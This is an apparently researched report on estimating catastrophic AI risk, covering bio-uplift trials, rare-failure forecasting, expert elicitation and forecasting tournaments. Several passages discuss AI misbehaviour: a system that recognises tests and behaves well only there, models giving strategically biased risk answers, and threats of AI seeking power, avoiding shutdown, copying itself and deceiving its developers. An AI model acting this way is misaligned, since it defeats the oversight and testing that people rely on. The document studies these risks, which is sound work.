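So few people succeeded that the main comparison is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the lower rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A large benefit from the mid-2025 models therefore looks unlikely for these novices, but a moderate one remains possible.

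The trial shows why an analyst should not infer uplift directly from AI models' scores on biology tests. The models did well on written tests, but participants struggled to get accurate help from them in the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also said that uplift and its baseline are hard to measure because some hands-on skills are hard to write down and biological data are variable.

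The two-branch model's invented inputs raise an attacker's chance of success sixfold, from 0.002 to 0.012. With the trial's factor of 1.42 instead, the chance would rise only to 0.0028, and the probability from the misuse branch would fall from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. With the upper limit of 2.62, it would be about 0.6 percent.

But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so it did not measure a whole attack. The AI models in the trial are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because AI models and people's skill in using them are improving.

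### From a trial result to a risk figure

Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had earlier worked out what a much larger effect would mean for society. In this scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates in a trial who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1 to 11 percent, and it also helps attackers produce plans that a panel of security experts considers satisfactory.

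The calculation multiplies five inputs to get the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The first four differ between three groups of people. Where the scenario changes an input, the table shows its value without AI and with AI.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
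| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Resulting attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 2.0 → 43.6 | 0.7 → 13.2 |

For graduates without AI, 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 gives 66,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.03 attempts a year per million people, they would make 2 attacks per 1,000 years. The three groups together would make 8.7 attacks per 1,000 years without AI and 68.8 with it.

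The fifth input is a 20 percent chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Multiplying by it gives a yearly risk of 0.17 percent without AI and 1.4 percent with it. Righetti's own results are slightly lower, at 0.15 and 1.05 percent, because they are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation. The 90 percent ranges are 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and 0.15 to 12.75 percent with it. A sixth input, the number of deaths in an epidemic, turns these risks into about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it.

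The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. If the only change were the rise in graduates' success rate from 1 to 11 percent, the yearly risk would go from 0.17 to 0.57 percent. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double the success rate of PhDs, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make graduates and everyone else twice as likely to try.

The weakest input is the rate at which capable people try. Righetti grades the evidence for this rate as low, and doubles the rate for two of the groups because an easier attack might attract more attackers. That effect is plausible, but trials of laboratory skills cannot test for it. Without the doubling, the risk with AI would be 0.8 percent instead of 1.4 percent. The choice of reference class matters even more. With the doubling kept, starting the graduates' rate at 0.01 per million instead of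 0.03 would give a total risk of 0.8 percent, and starting it at 0.1 would give 3.4 percent.

Righetti also rates the evidence as low for laboratory success and for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. There is much better evidence for the number of people in each group, from education and wealth statistics, and for deaths, from natural pandemics, but it can't make up for the poor data on the other inputs.

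The same calculation can use results from the trial that Hong and colleagues ran. If AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.42 for graduates and everyone else, and nothing else changes, the yearly risk rises from 0.17 to 0.20 percent. At the upper limit of 2.62, it rises to 0.26 percent. These figures are for mid-2025 models, and they leave out any help with planning an attack and any increase in the number of people who attempt one.

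### Misbehaviour too rare to appear in tests

Nobody can observe an AI system's goals directly, so the nearest measurement is how often it misbehaves. This is a loose proxy, because a system can misbehave by accident or behave well despite having the wrong goals. Failure counts are also unreliable because they leave out failures that nobody notices, and Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error.

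The rule of three also applies to tests. If a developer tries 1,000 queries and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Over a billion queries, that rate would produce 3 million dangerous answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, describe a way to learn more from a small test. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that it normally refuses may occasionally get a dangerous answer. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They can often calculate this probability, even when it is tiny, from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

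They then look at how the riskiest queries become riskier as the test grows. Let Q(n) be the probability of a bad answer that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the risk of the worst query in a set of n. They found that it often follows a simple pattern:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of a bad answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of a bad answer. The worst of 10 million would have a more than 1 percent chance, although the original test probably produced no bad answers.

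To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also tested multiple-choice questions in which a model could seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. There, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the small test found no instructions that made the bad choice more likely than not.

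These results are useful, but the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the pattern continues that far. A model may also choose differently in an invented multiple-choice question than it would with real tools.

Another method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make a failure likely and then corrects for how rare they are. Suppose one unusual kind of request makes up a millionth of real use, and the model fails on 10 percent of such requests. A tester can measure the 10 percent by trying many of them, then multiply by a millionth to estimate that they cause one failure in every 10 million requests overall. The estimate leaves out failures from any dangerous requests that the search doesn't find.

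The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating a network's failure rate without finding any input that causes a failure. Researchers would study the signals inside the network and calculate how often a dangerous combination should occur. In one example, a catastrophe requires 20 signals to be active at once, and each is active 1 percent of the time. The probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the signals are independent, but it could be vastly higher if they tend to be active together. Dependence causes large errors at an AND gate for the same reason.

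So far, this approach has not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two on small language models and found importance sampling more accurate, although both did better than random testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. According to the paper, one method of recombining internal signals can give biased estimates, because signals can be uncorrelated without being independent. In these experiments, the rare event was a particular output word, which is much easier to define than a catastrophic action.

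### When a model can recognise a test

All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, which would not be true of a system that pretended to be safe. Suppose such a system would take a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 99.9 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see a harmful action in one test in a million, 1,000 times less often than in real use.

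The testers could correct the rate only if they knew how often the system recognises tests, and a system that hides its goals might hide this too. More tests of the same kind would make the misleading rate more precise but no closer to the true rate. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same limitation, because they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source.

The Alignment Research Center is somewhat hopeful because no system is likely to recognise tests perfectly. Even a harmful system that is very good at recognising them would sometimes mistake a test for real use and act harmfully. Its failure rate in tests would be tiny but much higher than that of a harmless system, which would have almost no chance of carrying out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. A sufficiently sensitive estimate of the failure rate could therefore distinguish the two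 systems, but current methods are far from sensitive enough for realistic systems.

### From lost control to mass death

The last input in the loss-of-control branch is the chance that more than 1 million people die after containment fails. The closest study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concerns a much worse outcome. In it, the US research organisation RAND asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in Scientific American (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*).

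The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every one of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Engineered pandemics were a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but deliberately releasing far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

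According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without humans. Vermeer's team thought it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps by accident.

The study did not estimate how likely an AI would be to try, so it can't supply a probability for the model. It is also much less informative about mass deaths than about extinction. One million people is about 0.0125 percent of humanity, and the nuclear war that fell short of extinction would kill many times that number. An analyst whose top event is extinction could use RAND's work to justify a final input much lower than the model's 0.8, but that work gives little reason to lower the estimate for 1 million deaths.

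One objection to RAND's conclusion, published with the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, is that an AI that had permanently taken control would not need to hurry. It could keep ordering people to make weapons or kill one another for as long as it liked. If so, the difficulty of killing everyone in a single attack matters much less once humans have lost control. The objection has less force in a model with a deadline of 2035, because an AI acting slowly might not have killed many people by then.

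### Inputs with no data

The share of attackers who can use a capable AI system is unmeasured mainly because nobody collects the data consistently. Police and AI companies could record whether people who planned attacks had used AI, and which systems. These records would leave out attackers who were never caught, but they would give the analyst a starting point.

The last three loss-of-control inputs are even harder to estimate from data, because they describe what happens after someone builds a system able to defeat human control, and no such system is known to have existed. The absence of past disasters can't give even an upper bound on these inputs, because the rule of three needs trials and there have been none. Experience with weaker systems might help, but an analyst would have to assume that developers and governments would treat a much more capable system similarly.

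Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Jackson and colleagues describe, assign broad bands of risk and write down the assumptions behind them instead of deriving exact probabilities from failure records. The bands for these three inputs would have to be very broad. Suppose the analyst knew that the first two inputs in the branch were exactly 0.5 and 0.3, but knew only that each of the other three was between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of the whole branch could then be anywhere from 0.015 percent to 11 percent.

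## Taking inputs from expert judgement

When there is no data for an input, the analyst has to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from them. The structure matters because a senior person in a meeting can sway everyone else, and people who answer alone may each interpret the question differently. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give meaningful estimates.

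### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri and colleagues used it for their survey of AI risks, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the areas of risk they knew. For each area, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the later rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers and could change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

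Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to a famous colleague, and repeated rounds help clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions. But experts may also move their answers toward the middle of the group's range simply because it is the middle, so growing agreement doesn't prove that the answers are improving.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a 2020 review of ways to estimate existential risks, credits conservation biologists with important innovations in structured elicitation. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which SaferAI has used for its cyberattack models, comes from this tradition. Each expert researches the question and answers privately. A facilitator then helps the experts compare their answers and discuss why they differ. Afterwards each expert gives a new private answer, and the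 facilitator combines these without pressing anyone to agree.

IDEA asks for a quantity in four parts. For the number of serious attempts at mass killing in the two-branch model, an expert would give:

1. the lowest plausible number
2. the highest plausible number
3. a best guess
4. the chance that the true number lies between the lowest and the highest.

Thinking about the extremes first discourages people from choosing a best guess and adding a narrow margin to it. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, lets the facilitator convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a low of 20, a high of 100, a best guess of 50 and a confidence of 60 percent. To turn this into a 90 percent range, the facilitator multiplies each distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 5 to 125. For probabilities, facilitators usually leave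 out the fourth question, because nobody observes a "true" probability that could fall inside the range.

IDEA normally gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the true answer has a 5 percent chance of being below the low value, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle value, and a 5 percent chance of being above the high value. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about 1 true answer should be below the low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value.

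The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose ranges missed the true value 8 times instead of 4, scores about 0.006. Cooke's method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving very wide ranges. If both experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 100 times the weight of the second. Experts below a cut-off score get no weight at all.

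The method works only if the test questions require the same skill as the real one. An analyst could test experts on damage from cyberattacks by using recent figures they haven't yet seen. It is much harder to think of a question with a known answer that would show who is good at judging whether people could contain a superhuman AI system.

Analysts can keep expert estimates useful for longer by asking conditional questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if language models reached certain test results or if various safeguards were in place. The experts thought that some of the test results would raise the risk substantially.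 If a language model reaches one of those results, an analyst can revise the input to the causal model without consulting the experts again.

### Combining several answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The analyst can report their arithmetic mean, their median or the geometric mean of their odds. To calculate the geometric mean, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability. The table shows all three results and how they change when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

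| Five credences (%) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 50 | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 0.0001, 1, 5, 20, 50 | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 90 | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

With the original five answers, the choice of rule for combining them changes the result almost fourfold. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers and barely changes if the most sceptical expert says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extremes at both ends, and a single answer of zero would make the result zero. The median depends only on the middle answer, so one extreme answer can't distort it, whether that expert was careless or saw something the others missed.

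Each rule suits a different assumption about what the experts know. If one of the five is right and the analyst has no idea which, the arithmetic mean, 15.2 percent, is the correct probability. If all five are making rough estimates from the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds is more natural. It also handles new evidence consistently, because if a report doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too. The arithmetic mean does not, since averaging the five revised probabilities gives 22.3 percent, while doubling the odds of the original mean gives 26.4 percent.

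When a model has several inputs, the order in which the analyst averages and multiplies also matters. Suppose one expert gives both steps of a two-step chain 10 percent, and another gives both 90 percent. Their totals are 1 and 81 percent, which average 41 percent. If the analyst averages each step first and then multiplies, the result is 25 percent. Averaging step by step ignores how each person's answers are related, which may have happened with the superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises. The analyst can avoid this by calculating each expert's total before combining them.

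### Language models as simulated experts

Language models are a cheaper source of judgements than human experts. An analyst assigns a model a role, such as a specialist in malicious software, gives it the background material an expert would get, and asks for a probability or a range. SaferAI has tried this alongside its human experts.

So far the evidence for simulated experts is encouraging but indirect. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a system by Capstick and colleagues in which a language model generates starting estimates for a statistical model, and human experts can improve them by adding their knowledge in ordinary language. Capstick and colleagues tested it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, which are far better defined than an input like failed containment. Selby and colleagues found that language models can supply useful starting estimates, and that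 assigning them an expert role helps. However, answers were inconsistent between models and biased toward well-documented settings. Quarks and colleagues obtained coherent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risks, but nobody has shown that their absolute level is accurate.

Using AI to estimate the danger from AI is also circular. Like the models that Kauk questioned, a simulated expert may only be repeating published human estimates. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may become better at recognising when they are being used to assess risk, and could then give strategically biased answers. These problems matter less for a narrow input that an analyst can check. For example, a trial can test a model's estimate of how many people will click on a phishing message.

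Simulated experts also share most of their errors. Averaging ten answers with errors of the same typical size cuts the typical error by 68 percent if the errors are independent, but by only 9 percent if they have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, adding a thousand more simulated experts would barely help. Agreement among fifty simulated experts therefore doesn't justify reporting a narrow range.

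### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, is the largest test of how experts and forecasters judge these risks. Its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes, worked in teams to refine their forecasts, and could win prizes for good written explanations. Hadshar reports the median AI forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

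| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that difference comes from how likely each group thought a catastrophe was, where the experts' median was 5.6 times as high. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that they differed much less on whether a catastrophe would end in extinction, with superforecasters giving that an 18 percent chance and experts 25 percent. The superforecasters' teams often argued that people in remote places would be hard to kill, but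 that argument is about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction, so it explains little of the gap between the groups.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive also explain little of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI able to replace all human labour, arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, so the ratio between the groups only fell from about nine to six. For extinction by 2200, the estimates were 3 percent and 7 percent, which means the superforecasters placed much of the risk after 2100.

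Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

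The experts were not a representative sample. According to a report excerpt quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A reader there points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, but only 19 percent of the superforecasters did. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The superforecasters had their own limitations, since most had earned their records on political and economic questions with deadlines within a year or two.

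The organisers couldn't reward accuracy about 2100 within the participants' lifetimes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent. Both estimates were far below their groups' medians. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, which may only mean that they knew one another's views.

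### How the format of a question changes tiny probabilities

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten example probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

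The arguments about AI hadn't changed between the two surveys. On a percentage scale, 1 percent looks like a small answer, and anyone who sticks to whole numbers can't go lower without saying zero. The examples in the follow-up suggested lower answers by including events much rarer than most people would think of unaided. Because the organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

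*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Asking for a probability can therefore inflate the estimate.

Nobody repeated the experiment on the experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with odds. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still matter. If the format changed the superforecasters' answers by a factor of ten, that change would be larger than the gap between their estimates of extinction risk and the experts'.

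One reason to split the question into smaller ones is that people have much more practice with chances between 5 and 95 percent than with chances of one in a million. A causal model can often produce a tiny total from inputs in that familiar range. When an input is itself tiny, an analyst can ask the expert to give it both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and to explain any difference. It may also help to ask whether the input is more or less likely than various events with known frequencies, provided those frequencies cover a wide range.

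### A 250-fold disagreement

In April and May 2023, some of the tournament's organisers studied why people disagree so much about the danger from AI. They brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10 percent chance of causing one by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent.

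After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the median estimates were 0.12 percent among the skeptical participants and 20 percent among the concerned ones. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. The initial 250-fold gap shows how far apart informed people can be, but it doesn't measure how much they usually disagree, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly.

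Misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, since the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it. The researchers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

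The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems that actually sought power. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This makes it harder for a causal model to settle the disagreement, because such a model is itself a long chain of reasoning.

The sceptical and concerned groups both expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 and 88 percent respectively. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far better than humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

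Moderate differences over four such steps can produce the whole 250-fold gap, even if no one holds an extreme view about any single step. For example, someone who gives each step a probability of 18 percent gets a total of 0.1 percent, and someone who gives each step 71 percent gets 25 percent. The participants didn't divide their estimates this way.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median probability was 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned group. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group in about 2045. A deadline of 2100 falls between those dates, which makes the difference between the groups look larger.

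Sceptics based their estimates on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that some of the gap may also come from vague terms, because a single probability mixes evidence for a catastrophe with ignorance about it.

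### Two expert panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and the public in waves. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the total variation in the panel's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

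The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of people within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, AI is still only a capable assistant, while if it is rapid, AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The forecasts come from Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

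| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the estimated risk five times as high over the longer periods and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Participants on both sides reasoned that rapid progress would leave policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before so many people died. To turn the table into one overall probability, an analyst would also need the probability of each scenario and an estimate of the risk if progress falls between them.

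The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent, compared with 35 percent from the public. The superforecasters gave this event a higher probability than the experts did, so they don't give low answers to every question about AI. Participants most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

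The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and elsewhere, produced much higher numbers. In 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 10 percent or more if nobody added new safeguards. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent and concentration of power at 18 percent. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average estimate was still above 10 percent in five areas and above 5 percent in all 24.

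MIT's experts and LEAP's answered different questions, so their answers don't show that MIT's experts were at least twenty times as worried about the years to 2030.

| | LEAP Wave 9 | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 10% of people die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale |
| Deadline | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Late 2030 |
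| Cause | AI in general | One of 24 areas of risk at a time |
| Assumption | Slow or rapid AI progress | No new safeguards, or practical ones |
| Figure given | Median | Mean |

Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people, so LEAP's threshold for deaths is 800 times the MIT study's. The MIT study also counts catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as a global collapse of democracy. Means also tend to exceed medians when a few people give very high answers. If nine experts say 5 percent and one says 90 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 13.5 percent.

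LEAP's smaller disaster is a closer match because it has the same financial threshold. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62 percent gives roughly 15 percent by 2031. This is below the MIT panel's 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP required only 50 deaths. Intangible harms and the use of means may account for the rest of the gap, or the MIT panel may have been more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually concerned, and that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting.

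The response scale may also have raised the answers. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so someone with no idea what would happen could reasonably put 20 points on each, including "catastrophic". The highest averages were close to 20 percent. The experts did not all answer this way, because they gave lower figures for other areas and for the scenario with safeguards. But a scale with more levels below "catastrophic" might have produced lower numbers. This matters because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance over five years as intolerable.

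An analyst can't add up the estimates for the 24 areas either, because the areas overlap and the same conditions could cause several catastrophes together. An AI system that helped to make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 catastrophes with a 10 percent chance each as independent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one. The researchers never asked for the chance of at least one and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

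### Whether skill on short-run questions carries over

If people who forecast the near future well also judged distant risks well, an analyst could give their answers more weight. The tournament allows a first test of this, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

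| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the experts by less, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did, so the AI experts' better results may be partly due to a general enthusiasm among experts for technology in their own fields.

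Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This is the best evidence here for consulting several people instead of one.

The researchers then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk from AI and found correlations close to zero. Weighting the participants by their short-run accuracy, an approach similar to Cooke's method, would therefore probably change the combined estimate very little.

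This doesn't prove that the skill fails to carry over. Thirty-eight questions are few, many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and the four AI results partly reflect one surprise about the pace of progress, so a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, there is good reason to expect the link to be weak, because people learn to forecast by finding out quickly whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

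Skill at short-run forecasting should matter more for some inputs than for others. It is sensible to ask a forecaster with a good record how many serious cyberattacks will happen next year. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether such forecasters can also judge how much a particular AI system would help at one stage of an attack. A good record on questions about test scores is very weak evidence that someone can estimate the probabilities of the last steps in the loss-of-control branch.

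Many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. The answer will show which group better understood how fast AI would improve. It will be much less informative about the goals of such systems or how well people would control them, which is where the sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 disagreed most.

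## Combining the inputs and stating the uncertainty

Data and expert judgement usually give a range for each input, and the analyst must combine these into one range for the top event. Monte Carlo simulation can do this, but the analyst has to specify whether the inputs vary independently or together. That choice can make the final range several times wider. If the events themselves depend on one another, the central estimate can also shift.

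*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint from June 2026, is a useful test case because it lists every input. It models the loss of human control by 2070 as a bow-tie and gives a probability of 12.8 percent. The 90 percent interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated results, is 11.3 to 14.4 percent, which is very narrow for an event that has never happened.

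### Recomputing a published bow-tie

The left side of the bow-tie has six threats, each with two or three safeguards. The probability that a threat leads to loss of control is the probability that it arises by 2070, multiplied by the probability of each of its safeguards failing when people need it.

| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance that each safeguard fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 0.15 | Containment 0.60, limits on computing power 0.40, alignment methods 0.45 | 1.62% |
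| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | Tests and audits 0.50, international rules 0.55, limits on computing power 0.40 | 1.98% |
| AI deceives its developers | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.60, monitoring 0.50, alignment methods 0.45 | 2.70% |
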